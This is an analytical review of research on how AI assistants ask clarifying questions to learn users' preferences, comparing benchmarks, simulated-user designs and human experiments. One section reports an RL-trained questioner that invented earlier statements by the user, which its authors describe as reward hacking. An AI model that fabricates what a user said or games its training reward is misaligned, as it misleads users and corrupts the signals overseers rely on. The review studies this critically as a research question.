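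### How far the population average gets without asking

The alignment scores are a serious objection to treating this as a test of questioning. The population average, which involves no questions, reached 72% to 82% of the oracle's improvement. It beat the reinforcement learning model, which asked five questions, on three of the four problem sets. CAPE beat the population average by only 4 to 6 percentage points.

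Bose and colleagues also replaced CAPE's choice of questions with random selection and kept the belief model. The final answers were almost as good.

| Strategy for choosing questions | MedQA | AIME | SocialIQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.43 | 4.36 | 4.34 | 4.32 |
| Information gain | 4.44 | 4.34 | 4.34 | 4.33 |
| Best of the four non-random strategies | 4.44 | 4.37 | 4.35 | 4.33 |

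On the judge's rating scale, which ends at 5, random questions scored 0.01 below the best strategy on every problem set, while scores varied by 0.01 to 0.04 between repeated trials. On AIME, random questions scored slightly above information gain. For their main results, the researchers used information gain only on CommonsenseQA and versions of uncertainty sampling on the other three sets.

Another experiment measures how much of the gap between the population average and a perfect profile the questions close. After five questions, adaptive selection had closed 24% of the gap and random selection 21%. Random selection needed a sixth question to match adaptive selection's result. Without the learned correlations between preferences, asking questions barely improved on the population average.

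Across the four problem sets, the population average achieves a mean of 75.5% of the oracle's improvement, leaving a gap of 24.5 points. Five random questions and the belief model's inferences close about a fifth of that gap, or about 5 points. Choosing the questions well adds less than one more point.

Bose and colleagues conclude that what CAPE infers after an answer matters far more than which question it asks. This is a fair reading of their data, but it is hard to reconcile with their description of the problem as finding the few criteria that matter, where they say random questions are ineffective. The arithmetic for 15 criteria is still correct, and random questions do miss most of a person's preferences, but these misses lower the score only a little.

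This is probably because the judge scores only the preferences in the user's profile and deducts nothing for catering to other tastes. An answer with clear steps, examples, a summary and some reassurance can cover whichever three things a person wants. People who care about a criterion may also tend to want the same thing from it. Both preferences in Piotr's profile, for example, have the highest possible value. If nearly everyone who cares about clear patterns wants more of them, an assistant can supply them without asking whether the user cares.

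This strategy fails when people want incompatible things. No tone can suit both the casual user and the formal one, and no advice about ibuprofen can suit both the runner and the pregnant woman. Questions are most useful in these cases, but an average over all users hides them. A more revealing test would report results separately for users with unusual preferences, deduct marks for material the user did not want, and use the population average as its zero point. On that scale, CAPE would score about 16% to 29%, and reinforcement learning would score below zero on three of the four problem sets.

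The average may do so well because language models wrote the profiles. A model asked to imagine what a careful instrument maker wants tends to give predictable answers, and CAPE may have learned those models' habits. But knowing what people usually want also helps a lot when the choices come from real people. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) used seven sets of such choices about travel, cars, beer and credit cards. Most come from surveys with hypothetical options, and one records actual trips in London.

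In one study, a language model estimated a person's trade-offs before seeing any of their choices, such as how many francs a Swiss traveller would pay to save an hour. These estimates became the starting predictions of a statistical model, which then learned from the person's choices one at a time. Accuracy on the first predictions was 5 to 40 percentage points higher than for a model that started without such estimates. On most of the datasets, giving the language model details about the person, such as a traveller's age, income and reason for the trip, helped only slightly more than giving it a description of the task alone.

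Questions may still help, since Arcanjo and colleagues varied background details and not people's answers about what they want. But their result suggests that much of what an assistant needs at the start is general knowledge about the task. That knowledge is also fairly easy to obtain, as the language model's predicted probabilities were about as good as those from a survey of roughly six to 40 people, depending on the dataset. An assistant with such knowledge can do well on a test like CAPE's with mediocre questions, even beating one that asks good questions but lacks the knowledge.

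The final alignment score in this study mostly measures how well the system infers a user's preferences from what people usually want. To measure how well it asks questions, researchers have to hold the inference fixed and vary only the questions, as Bose and colleagues did with random selection. They found almost no difference between good and bad questioning strategies on this benchmark. Their results combine all users, so they don't show whether better questions would matter more for users with unusual needs.

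### Choosing a question from a list

For each task, CAPE also receives a list of criteria that covers everything the users might care about, and it selects one at a time instead of generating its own questions. The users' answers become ratings on those criteria. Its regressions work only for criteria that appeared in the training profiles, so even the held-out problems involve kinds of preference it was trained on.

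An assistant in ordinary use has no such list. To help Piotr with the psychiatry problem, it would have to infer on its own that someone might want the symptoms grouped into recognizable patterns, which is a different skill from choosing "pattern recognition highlighting" out of 15 options. Bose and colleagues leave free-form questions and the automatic discovery of criteria to future work.

One of their side experiments suggests that the missing skill is hard to train. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model that received no list and had to make up its own questions. Whatever the task, it began every conversation they examined by asking how the user would like information presented. It then asked Piotr about real-world examples, technical terminology, his preferred way of learning and the organization of the material. He answered three of the five questions, asking for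 a very detailed explanation, some technical terms and a step-by-step approach, but none of the questions touched on the two preferences in his profile. The questions were sensible, and a person might have been glad to answer them. We can't tell from CAPE's score whether CAPE would have thought of better ones.

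## Whether a passive user separates questioning skill from communication style

Researchers can credit an assistant's questions for what it learned only if the user would not have volunteered the information anyway. Li and colleagues give this as a reason for making the simulated user in *PrefDisco* passive, claiming that passivity "isolates models' questioning capabilities from user communication style". Bose and colleagues claim only that the passive user in their tests of CAPE separates an assistant's skill at seeking information from the user's initiative. This narrower claim is easier to defend because initiative is only one part of how a person communicates.

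### The argument for passivity

What an assistant learns in a conversation comes from two sources:

learned = asked for + volunteered

With a passive user, the second term is zero. If one assistant then learns more than another, the difference must come from their questions.

Suppose the man with back pain has six hidden preferences: plain language, a short answer, exercises he can do at home, no medicines, tips for sitting at a desk and a list of warning signs. One assistant asks how technical the answer should be, how long it should be and whether he is open to medicines. Another asks whether he wants citations, some history of the treatments and a comparison of their prices, none of which matter to him. If he is passive, the first assistant learns three preferences and the second learns none. If he is talkative and adds two unasked preferences to each of his three replies, both assistants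 learn all six.

| Questions asked so far | Passive user, good questions | Passive user, useless questions | Talkative user, good questions | Talkative user, useless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The talkative user hides the difference between the assistants only because he runs out of preferences. After two questions, the better assistant is still ahead by six preferences to four. If he had twelve preferences, the better assistant would learn nine after three questions and the other would learn six, the same gap of three as with the passive user. In this simple model, volunteering adds the same amount to both totals, so it doesn't change the gap.

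Researchers could keep the simulated user talkative and either give him a longer profile, allow the assistant fewer questions, or record when each preference came out. Making him passive is simpler. It also removes an element of luck, since a talkative user may happen to mention preferences that the better assistant was about to ask for.

### A fair comparison needs only a consistent user

Li and colleagues also say that the passive user provides controlled conditions. But control requires only that every assistant meets the same kind of user, so a user who always rambled would work equally well. Zhang and colleagues list two separate principles for the simulated user in VagueBench. Consistency means that identical questions get the same kind of reply, and minimal disclosure means that the user reveals only information that precisely matches the question. Consistency is enough to make the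 comparison fair, so minimal disclosure is a separate decision about what the user is like.

Passivity is itself a communication style, and a rather extreme one. Bose and colleagues accurately say in their limitations section that their simulated users hold verbosity and cooperation fixed. This makes the comparison between systems fair, but it doesn't remove the influence of communication style on the results. The system that does best with passive users might not do best with users who communicate differently.

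### Open questions

The argument also assumes a clear distinction between what an assistant asked for and what the user volunteered. Open questions make this distinction less clear. If an assistant asks the man with back pain, "What would make this advice useful to you?" and he mentions home exercises and his desk job, he has answered the question but also chosen the topics himself.

One assistant might ask three such open questions, while another asks three specific questions, each about a different preference. If a forthcoming user answers each open question with two preferences and each specific question with one, the open questions bring out all six preferences and the specific ones bring out three. The passive user in *PrefDisco* may state a preference only when asked about it directly, so the specific questions still bring out three but the open ones bring out none. Changing the user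 therefore reverses which assistant does better, even though each assistant's questions stay the same.

The simulated patients in *The Dialogue That Heals* (2025), a test of AI doctors, follow a rule between these two. In each turn, the patient reveals up to three relevant items from its profile. The doctor therefore has to keep asking questions to learn the rest, but a broad question can still bring out more than a narrow one.

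Open questions arguably deserve little credit, because they leave the user to work out what is relevant, and *PrefDisco* is partly about people who find that hard. A strict simulated user therefore suits a researcher who wants to know whether an assistant can think of the right topics on its own. But drawing people out is also a questioning skill, and a test with a strict user doesn't reward it.

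### The assistant that invented earlier statements

Bose and colleagues support their choice of a passive user with a run that used a cooperative, more talkative one. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to question this user, gave it the list of possible criteria and let it ask about them in ordinary language. This is the model that kept telling Piotr, the instrument maker, that he had already mentioned things. Its first question begins, "You mentioned you have a social learning energy preference," and its last credits him with knowledge of complications from blood transfusions.

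Bose and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing the intended job. They say the simulated user's cooperation hid the failure during training.

The model made things up in this conversation, but the conversation does not show that it was rewarded for doing so. The model found neither of Piotr's two preferences, so it is hard to see how the false claims could have been rewarded here. They may have come from the list of criteria instead. Phrases such as "diagnostic process familiarity" read like entries on that list, and the model may have learned to treat the entries as things the user had said.

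The run also cannot show that cooperation caused the problem. In the main experiments, the passive user answered with a rating or said he had no strong preference, and the trained model asked for each rating in fixed wording that left little room for "You mentioned". The run therefore differs from the main experiments in both how the assistant asks and how the user replies, and either could explain the result.

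A passive user would probably not have caught the false claims anyway, since its prompt leaves out the earlier conversation and discourages unrequested corrections.

Piotr lacked a readiness to reject false claims, which is separate from passivity. Deng and colleagues' strict simulated customer volunteers nothing, yet sometimes falsely says there is nothing more to tell. A cooperative user could be scrupulous and correct the assistant before elaborating. Researchers could separate the two properties by training the same questioner with four simulated users. Two would be passive and two cooperative, and one of each pair would have the conversation history and an instruction to correct mistakes. If the inventions disappeared whenever the user could object, talkativeness would not be their cause.

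The run exposes a weakness in the argument for passivity. The assistant's wording can change the user's reply. "How long should the answer be?" and "You'd like a short answer, wouldn't you?" are about the same preference, but a language model playing the user may agree with the second whatever its profile contains. The assistant would then appear to have learned a preference that it had itself suggested.

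*Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) has a design that could measure this effect. It tests simulated users against five versions of an assistant that differ only in how they respond. The tersest reports only success or failure. Another responds to a failure by suggesting one or two alternatives outside the user's goal, to see whether the user keeps to its instructions. Researchers testing clarifying questions could ask the user each question in a neutral form, a leading form and a form with a false premise, then compare the replies with the user's profile.

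### How to test whether style matters

The separation claim is testable. Researchers would take several assistants, let each of them question users of several styles with the same hidden profiles, and see whether the assistants keep their order. The score of an assistant with a particular user can be written as:

score = overall average + assistant effect + user effect + interaction

The user effect is how much easier or harder a style is for all assistants, so it doesn't bias comparisons between them. The interaction is how much better or worse a particular assistant does with a particular style than the other terms predict. If the interactions are small, the ranking from a passive user will hold for other users. In the example with open and specific questions, the interaction is large enough to reverse the ranking.

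The experiment would need profiles too long for a talkative user to reveal in full, and enough repeated conversations to distinguish a real change in the assistants' ranking from chance. It should also record what each assistant learned, as well as score the final answer.

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) uses a similar design. Its simulated users can be cooperative, vague or contradictory, but their hidden intent stays the same. This is meant to separate how well an assistant finds the intent in ideal conditions from how well it copes with poor replies. In that benchmark, a cooperative user is mainly one who answers valid questions directly, which a passive user also does. The three styles therefore vary the quality of users' answers more than how much they volunteer.

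### Six kinds of user in ClarifyMT-Bench

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ClarifyMT-Bench*, report results for ten models by the kind of user. They began with 1,020 ambiguous requests, such as "Please tell me about the seal," each paired with a clarifying question. They then wrote replies from six personas, which produced 6,120 short conversations:

- A precise user supplies exactly the missing information.
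- A partial-vague user gives a hesitant or incomplete answer.
- An off-focus user talks about something else.
- A contradictory user gives inconsistent information.
- A factually wrong user says something untrue.
- A refusing user declines to answer or tells the assistant to get on with it.

The model being tested reads the conversation so far and either asks another question or answers. The correct choice is to answer after a precise reply or a refusal, and to ask again after any of the other four kinds of reply. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, with models ordered by their results for precise users.

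| Model | Precise | Refusing | Partial-vague | Off-focus | Contradictory | Factually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96.6 | 72.9 | 36.5 | 60.3 | 42.4 | 38.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93.8 | 59.8 | 67.7 | 78.9 | 72.5 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.4 | 39.0 | 85.1 | 90.9 | 88.7 | 88.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70.0 | 31.5 | 85.0 | 82.1 | 85.6 | 78.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.2 | 40.7 | 81.9 | 89.1 | 82.0 | 69.9 |
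| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.0 | 49.1 | 77.4 | 78.8 | 73.7 | 64.4 |
| o3 | 55.9 | 56.5 | 73.3 | 76.8 | 68.1 | 54.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.7 | 14.5 | 95.5 | 94.5 | 97.4 | 83.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 44.4 | 75.6 | 87.5 | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8 | 35.6 | 94.8 | 96.1 | 91.9 | 93.7 |

The ranking depends heavily on the persona. Qwen 2.5 7B comes first with precise users and last with partial-vague ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rises from last to second. The correlation between the two rankings is about −0.5, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Only the four models in the middle keep their places.

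Most of this seemingly strong evidence against the separation claim comes from the scoring. The persona largely determines whether the model should answer or ask again, so a model that tends to answer will do well with precise and refusing users and badly with the rest, while a model that tends to ask will show the opposite pattern. A program that always asked again would average 66.7% across the six personas, above o3's 64.2% and Qwen 2.5 7B's 57.9%. Among the personas that call for another question, models rank much more consistently, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 between partial-vague and contradictory users.

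The users' replies were also written in advance, in response to a question that the tested model did not ask, so a model cannot get a better reply by phrasing its questions well. None of the six personas is defined by volunteering extra preferences, so the benchmark cannot compare a passive user with a cooperative one. It does show that the kind of reply a model receives strongly affects whether it decides correctly to ask again.

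Luo and colleagues also report that accuracy drops sharply as conversations get longer, but part of the drop seems to come from how they calculate it. For o3, accuracy falls from 71.8% on the first choice to 46.1% on the second. The second figure equals the first multiplied by o3's average across the six personas, and the same calculation comes within a point of the published figure for every other model. The second score apparently requires both choices to be right, so it would fall even if a model handled the user's reply as well as it handled the request.

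### Recognizing the user's style

The same study suggests that completely separating questioning skill from the user's style may be a mistake, because adapting to the person is part of asking well. Luo and colleagues built a system called ClarifyAgent, which predicts which of the six personas the user has before deciding whether to ask a question. With Qwen 2.5 7B as the underlying model, average accuracy rose from 57.9% to 88.0%. Without the persona-prediction component, accuracy with partial-vague users fell from 85.8% to 67.2%, while accuracy with precise and refusing users rose.

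These gains probably overstate the value of recognizing a user's communication style, because the system chooses from the same six personas that produced the test conversations, and identifying the right persona almost determines the correct response. Still, users who refuse to answer need different responses from users who answer vaguely. A test in which every user is passive cannot show whether an assistant can tell them apart.

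Assistants may also change their behaviour to suit the user. In *DischargeBench* (2026), eight models explain discharge instructions to simulated hospital patients with different personalities. The models tended to use more advanced language with conscientious patients and simpler language with patients who play down their problems. If assistants adapt their questions in the same way, a test with a passive user will show only the questions they ask people who say little.

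### Evidence from other simulated users

In *DischargeBench*, the gap between models also depends on the user. One of its scores reflects whether the patient has understood, for instance whether they can restate their diagnosis. Every model scored lowest with distrustful patients. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 0.80 with neutral patients to 0.53 with distrustful ones, while Qwen3-4B, a very small model, stayed between 0.51 and 0.59 with every type of patient. GPT-5.5's lead was therefore at least 0.21 with neutral patients but only about 0.02 with distrustful ones. The models were explaining rather than eliciting preferences, but the result shows that a difference between models can be obvious with one kind of user and nearly disappear with another.

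*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) found that the top ranking was more stable. It tested four assistants that offer help without being asked, using simulated users run by different language models. Every simulated user accepted a larger share of offers from Claude 4.5 Sonnet than from any other assistant. That share was 49.5% with a user run by Claude, 79.8% with GPT-5-mini and 80.0% with Qwen.

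Changing the simulated user changed the spread between the assistants in opposite directions for the two scores. Acceptance rates ranged from 23% to 49% with the strict Claude user, but only from 74% to 80% with the lenient Qwen user. Task success ranged from 13% to 26% with the Claude user and from 11% to 44% with the Qwen user. The strict user therefore separated the assistants more on acceptance but less on task success, so we can't assume that the most demanding user always gives the most informative test.

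Changing the language model that plays the user can also change an assistant's score, even when the user's instructions stay the same. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that GPT-4o's success rate as the agent differed by nearly nine percentage points between users simulated by Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), UserLM-8b, a model trained to write like a user, produced more varied conversations than GPT-4o did in the user role, and assistants performed worse with it. Such differences would not affect a ranking if every assistant's score changed by the same amount. Even so, "passive" does not fully describe a simulated user, because two models given the same passive prompt may behave differently.

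### Changing only what reaches the assistant

Most of these studies change a user's style by changing the prompt or the model. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025), for example, creates users who are impatient, go off on tangents, write incomplete messages or ask for services that do not exist. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), Bao, Zhang and colleagues object that prompting a user to be vaguer also changes what the user knows, wants and does, so it is unclear which change affected the result. They instead keep the user the same and give each sentence of its reply a fixed chance of being replaced with "[inaudible]" before it reaches the assistant. The user still sees its original reply.

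The experiments tested differently trained versions of two small Qwen3.5 models on customer-service and booking tasks. Hiding 40% of the sentences usually lowered a version's score by about five to fifteen percentage points. A prompt warning the assistant that replies might be incomplete made it ask five times as often after a hidden sentence, but success on the booking tasks hardly changed. The assistants had trouble recognizing what was missing and flagged about half of the details they had already received as missing.

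On the booking tasks, the ranking of the versions stayed mostly the same across masking levels. The same one of the seven versions ranked first at every level, for both model sizes. The rank correlation between complete replies and heavily masked ones was 0.93 for the smaller model and 0.75 for the larger. On the customer-service tasks it was only about 0.3 for the larger model, but most of those scores were close together. Three runs of a single configuration on the booking tasks differed by as much as 6.1 points, so some of the changes in ranking are probably due to chance.

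This is moderate evidence that rankings can persist when users convey less. But the seven versions share a base model and differ only in training, so they probably ask questions in more similar ways than assistants from different companies do. The masking also removes both answers and volunteered details, whereas a passive user leaves out only the volunteered details.

A small change to the method would test the claim about passive users. A cooperative user would write a full reply, and a program would label each sentence as either answering the question or adding something extra. One assistant would receive the whole reply and another only the answer. The user's knowledge, preferences and wording would be the same in both cases, so the only difference would be whether the assistant saw the volunteered information. The program would also have to remove the hidden sentences from the user's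 own record, or the user might later refuse to repeat something the assistant had never seen. Answers to open-ended questions would still be hard to label, since someone has to decide how much of a long reply the assistant asked for.

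## Whether real people behave this way, and whether results carry over to them

People may or may not volunteer as little as a passive simulated user does, but that alone doesn't determine whether assistants that do well with that user also do well with people. A test could rank assistants correctly even if its simulated user is unrealistic. It could also rank them wrongly with a lifelike user, if people responded well to a kind of question that the simulated user did not.

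### The evidence behind the passive user

Bose and colleagues write that their passive user "matches documented human-AI interaction", in which people give little information unless prompted. Their only citation for this is a 2020 work by Sundar, which appeared two years before ChatGPT and so can't have recorded how people write to assistants of that kind. In *PrefDisco*, Li and colleagues cite nothing on how much people disclose when asked a question. They defend the passive user mainly as demanding and controlled, but a test can be both without resembling ordinary use.

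Bose and colleagues also state that the human evaluation in *PrefDisco* validates the criteria's realism, the simulation and the judge's reliability. The evaluation that *PrefDisco* describes in its main text covers only part of the first. Li and colleagues took 20 scenarios, two from each problem set, and listed 20 attributes for each. A language model had classified ten of the 20 as relevant and ten as irrelevant. Three annotators then labelled all 400 attributes themselves. Their agreement was 0.463 on Fleiss' kappa, a counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two people. Li and colleagues call this moderate, and reasonable for a subjective task.

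They also report "61.5% accuracy against majority voting" without saying whose accuracy it is. It must be the language model's, because when three annotators choose between two labels, at least two of them are always in the majority, so their average agreement with it can't fall below 67%. The model therefore disagreed with most of the annotators on about 154 of the 400 attributes. Labelling a random half of the attributes as relevant would have given about 50% accuracy.

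This is weak support for the hidden profiles and doesn't bear on the simulated user's replies, because an annotator can decide whether visual aids matter to a florist with a mathematics problem without reading the conversation. The human checks in *iPrefBench* and VagueBench did cover the replies, but not whether people would reply that way, and a simulated user can follow its instructions perfectly and still be unlike anyone who would use the product.

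### Why people leave things out

Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, explain omission as a way to save effort. Someone who asks for a picture of a robot relaxing under a tree may slightly prefer an oak, but not enough to bother typing it. An ideally rational user would state exactly the preferences that are worth the time to state, and accept a good-enough result on the rest.

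On this account, people state their strong preferences and leave out their weak ones. The passive simulated users in *PrefDisco* and in the tests of CAPE withhold both. A pregnant woman who knows that ibuprofen could harm her baby would surely mention the pregnancy when she asks about a headache, because it takes only three words.

People may also stay silent because they don't know what to say, not just to save effort. Park and colleagues describe a traveller who can't say what kind of visitor she is because she doesn't yet know the city. The pregnant woman might not know that the choice of painkiller matters. People like these can fail to mention even a strong preference, so the passive user is a more realistic model of them.

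Park and colleagues then use a mathematical model to work out when an assistant should ask. A user has n preferences, each either yes or no. There are two types of user. Everyone of one type starts with "no" on all n, everyone of the other type starts with "yes", and each preference then flips with probability p. The assistant asks about k of the preferences and fills in the others with its best guesses. If B of those guesses are wrong, the user's benefit is:

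benefit = n − k − B

Answering a question therefore costs the user as much as one wrong guess. Suppose a traveller has ten preferences, the types are equally common and p is 0.1. An assistant that asks nothing gets five preferences wrong on average, so the benefit is 5. One answer reveals the traveller's type with 90% reliability, which makes each of the nine remaining guesses right with probability

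0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The assistant then makes 1.62 wrong guesses on average, for a benefit of 10 − 1 − 1.62 = 7.38. A second question would reduce the benefit to 6.56, so asking just one is best.

The result changes if 90% of travellers belong to one type. An assistant that asks nothing and assumes the common type gets 82% of preferences right, for an average benefit of 8.2. Asking one question lowers the average to 7.38, so asking nothing is best on average. But it gives travellers of the common type a benefit of 9 and the others only 1. The population average caused the same problem for CAPE.

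Park and colleagues illustrate the conflict with 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, counting each person's top two as preferences. They treated asking a question as 0.3 times as bad as making a wrong guess. Average benefit was highest with four questions. When they gave extra weight to the people with the worst results, the best number rose to nine and then to all ten.

The model gives a reason people might say little, but it does not test whether they do. The model's user is passive, and the sushi data contain rankings but no conversations. Measuring how much people disclose requires data from people who write their own requests and replies.

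### Training an assistant to ask about pictures

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* trains an assistant with simulated users and then tests it with people. The assistant has to find out what picture a user wants and write a description from which an image generator can produce it.

The researchers began with detailed descriptions of photographs, written by people. A language model split each description into 20 to 45 facts and rated how much each affected the picture. The program then hid up to 15 facts, and the language model rewrote the rest as a short request. One request describes a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a dark pole, with two birds on a light pole in the corner. It leaves out eight facts, including that the sign shows a black horse and buggy, that they face right and that the sky is blue.

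The program was more likely to hide important facts than trivial ones. Park and colleagues' rational user would mention important facts first, such as the horse and buggy. The simulated requests therefore leave out more of the important facts than this account of people predicts.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, an inexpensive Google model, plays the user and sees the full description. Its prompt tells it to be passive and to answer only the most relevant part of a question about several things. If a question is open-ended, it replies, "Ask me about one specific thing." If the description doesn't contain the answer, it says it has no preference. Using separate replies avoids some of the false denials possible in VagueBench.

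The user comes in two versions. The patient one answers every question. The impatient one stops at a random point, and the chance that it answers at most b of B questions is:

P(at most b answers) = (b ÷ B)^1.5

With eight questions, it stops after four or fewer about 35% of the time and answers all eight about 18% of the time.

The assistant was Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. After each conversation it wrote a full description of the picture, and its training reward was the share of the hidden facts that this description contained. The researchers trained one copy with patient users and another with impatient ones, then tested both on 78 new pictures, with as many questions as there were hidden facts.

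| Assistant | No questions | Patient user | Impatient user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.8% | 27.7% | about 28% |
| Trained with patient users | 13.6% | 78.2% | 69.1% |
| Trained with impatient users | 18.2% | 76.4% | 65.9% |

The percentages are shares of hidden facts recovered. Without questions, the trained assistants recovered about as little as the untrained one, so training had improved their conversations rather than their guesses. The untrained assistant recovered no fewer facts when users left early, presumably because its later questions were uncovering little.

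The assistant trained with impatient users did slightly worse, even with impatient users, than the copy trained only with patient ones. When the trained assistants could decide when to stop, they generally asked too few questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less.

### The audit of the simulated answers

The researchers had a language model review 667 of the patient user's answers to each trained assistant, to check that the assistants had not simply exploited a simulated user that gave away too much. For every hidden fact in an answer, the model recorded whether the assistant had asked for that fact specifically, had asked about its topic, or had not asked about it at all. For example, "Is there a horse and buggy on the sign?" would count as specific, and "What does the sign show?" would count as asking about the topic.

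| | Trained with patient users | Trained with impatient users |
|---|---|---|
| Stated facts asked for specifically | 18% | 15% |
| Stated facts asked for by topic | 81% | 83% |
| Stated facts volunteered | 1% | 3% |
| Answers with two or more hidden facts | 31% | 20% |
| Answers that deflected the question | 5% | 15% |
| Answers that gave no preference | 15% | 17% |

The simulated user volunteered almost nothing, but it often broke the rule about giving only one detail at a time. When the patient-trained assistant asked a question, nearly a third of the answers contained at least two hidden facts. For example, a natural answer to "What does the sign show?" is "a black horse and buggy, facing right", which gives away two. The researchers' conclusion that the assistants recovered most facts by asking for them is fair if naming the topic counts as asking.

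A large part of the assistants' success therefore depended on how generously the simulated user interpreted a topic. A stricter user might have said only "a horse and buggy" or rejected the question as too broad. The assistants might then have learned to ask narrower questions.

The audit has other gaps. The reviewer was Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which had also played the user and judged the descriptions, so it may have shared the simulator's misreadings. The published figures also don't include a rate for false answers. The simulated user claimed no preference in about one answer in six, and some of those claims may have been wrong.

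### The same assistant with 76 people

The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment. Participants saw a photograph and wrote a request for an image that would match it as closely as possible. The assistant asked up to 15 questions, one at a time, and participants could stop whenever they liked. The program generated one image at the end. Each participant completed six rounds, three with the untrained assistant and three with the copy trained on patient users, in random order. They were paid by the hour and expected a bonus that depended on how closely their images matched the photographs.

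The analysis covers 76 people and 456 rounds. The researchers relaxed their planned rule for excluding very short sessions, which affected three participants.

No program had hidden any facts this time, so the researchers had no list of facts to score against. Instead, they used an embedding model, which turns a text or an image into a list of numbers, and measured how similar two of these lists were, with a maximum score of 1. They calculated how much closer the assistant's final description was to the reference description than the participant's own request had been. They also generated an image from each of the two texts and compared both images with the photograph in the same way. With the trained assistant, similarity to the reference description rose by 0.035 on average, compared with 0.018 for the untrained one. The image's similarity to the photograph rose by 0.016, compared with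 0.009.

The next table shows the trained assistant's advantage over the untrained one in all four comparisons. The first column of results is for impatient simulated users with a fixed number of questions, the simulated condition closest to the human experiment.

| Comparison | Simulated users | People | People, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description with reference description | 0.14 | 0.017 | 0.034 |
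| Image with photograph | 0.04 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| Image with reference description | 0.06 | 0.014 | 0.023 |
| Description with photograph | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.015 |

The trained assistant's advantages with people are all statistically significant, but only about an eighth to a quarter as large as with simulated users. On each measure, the difference between assistants explains less than 2% of the variation between rounds. On the last measure, similarity fell with both assistants, though it fell less with the trained one.

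Real people's requests probably left out less information for the assistant to find. Half of the requests had 74 words or more, and no program had removed the most important details. A smaller advantage with real people therefore doesn't prove that the assistant had become worse at asking questions.

The researchers emphasize the adjusted figures, which compare rounds with the same photograph and the same number of answers and are up to twice as large as the unadjusted ones. One reason to prefer the unadjusted figures is that the assistant affected how many questions people answered, so holding that number constant removes part of its effect. The adjustment may also compare unlike rounds, such as one in which a participant gave up and one in which they felt they had said enough. The unadjusted figures show what a person would gain by switching assistants.

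Participants answered 2.8 questions per round with the trained assistant and 4.9 with the untrained one. Rounds averaged 440 seconds with the trained assistant and 534 with the untrained one. The trained assistant saved time by asking fewer questions, since rounds with equal numbers of answers took almost equally long. Its conversations still contained more words, because both the questions and the answers were longer.

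This is good evidence that practice with a nearly passive simulated user can make an assistant better with people. It is much weaker evidence that scores from such users rank assistants correctly. The experiment compared only a trained assistant with its untrained version, and almost any sensible training might have produced the same order. The two trained copies scored within about two to four points of each other with simulated users, but people tried only one of them, so we can't tell from this experiment whether differences of that size would hold up with real people.

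### How much people said

In the same experiment, participants had the photograph in front of them throughout and believed they would earn more for a close match. They still left out details that the assistant's questions could recover. People can therefore make an incomplete first request even when they are willing and informed.

How much participants said seems to have depended on the question. The untrained assistant asked narrower questions, such as "What color are the lanterns?", and got answers such as "light blue" and "Brown table". The trained assistant more often asked what to include in the foreground, the background or the scene as a whole. One participant replied, "Both cats are sitting upright looking forward toward the camera." Adjusted for the photograph and the number of answers, replies to the trained assistant were about 17 words longer.

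A language model picked out these patterns and the quotations, and the study doesn't report how often people volunteered more than they were asked for. But the answers suggest that the same person can resemble a passive user when asked about a color and a cooperative one when asked about a scene. A simulated user with a fixed level of disclosure would not reproduce this variation.

It may also explain part of the trained assistant's success. In training, broad questions about a topic worked because the simulated user often revealed two facts in one answer. Real people may have revealed even more. If so, the skill carried over partly because both kinds of user broke the strict rule of one detail per answer. Training with the stricter *PrefDisco* user might produce an assistant that asks people questions that are too narrow, but nobody has tested this.

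People also differed from the simulated users in when they stopped. The impatient user's patience is a random number unrelated to the quality of the questions, whereas participants left earlier with the better assistant. The researchers suggest that people stop once they feel they have communicated enough, and they propose a simulated user whose patience depends on what is still missing. Tiredness could also have contributed, because the trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer than the untrained one's, and it is impossible to tell from the number of answers alone whether people stopped because they were satisfied or tired.

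### What questions do to the person who answers them

Unlike simulated users, people have opinions of the assistant that could affect how carefully they read its answer. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether clarifying questions change how people use the answer that follows.

The researchers recruited 180 people and gave each three everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or planning a night in New York. Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, and the other half got a recommendation immediately. Each recommendation covered three parts of the decision. Of the three recommendations each person saw, one met all the stated requirements and the other two each broke one. In the smart lock scenario, for example, the lock had to be in place within a week. One flawed recommendation respected the person's wish to install it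 themselves but chose a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Flawed answers in which the person named the flaw | 38% | 30% |
| Answers for which the person requested a different option as a matter of preference | 19% | 11% |
| Time spent reading an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
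| "The assistant understood" what mattered (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

The difference in naming the flaw could be due to chance, but the other differences in the table are statistically significant. Overall, people who had answered questions accepted 60% of the answers unchanged, compared with 46% for the others, an effect size of 0.38 standard deviations. The effect on reading time was larger, at 0.54 standard deviations. Ratings of trust in the assistant did not differ significantly.

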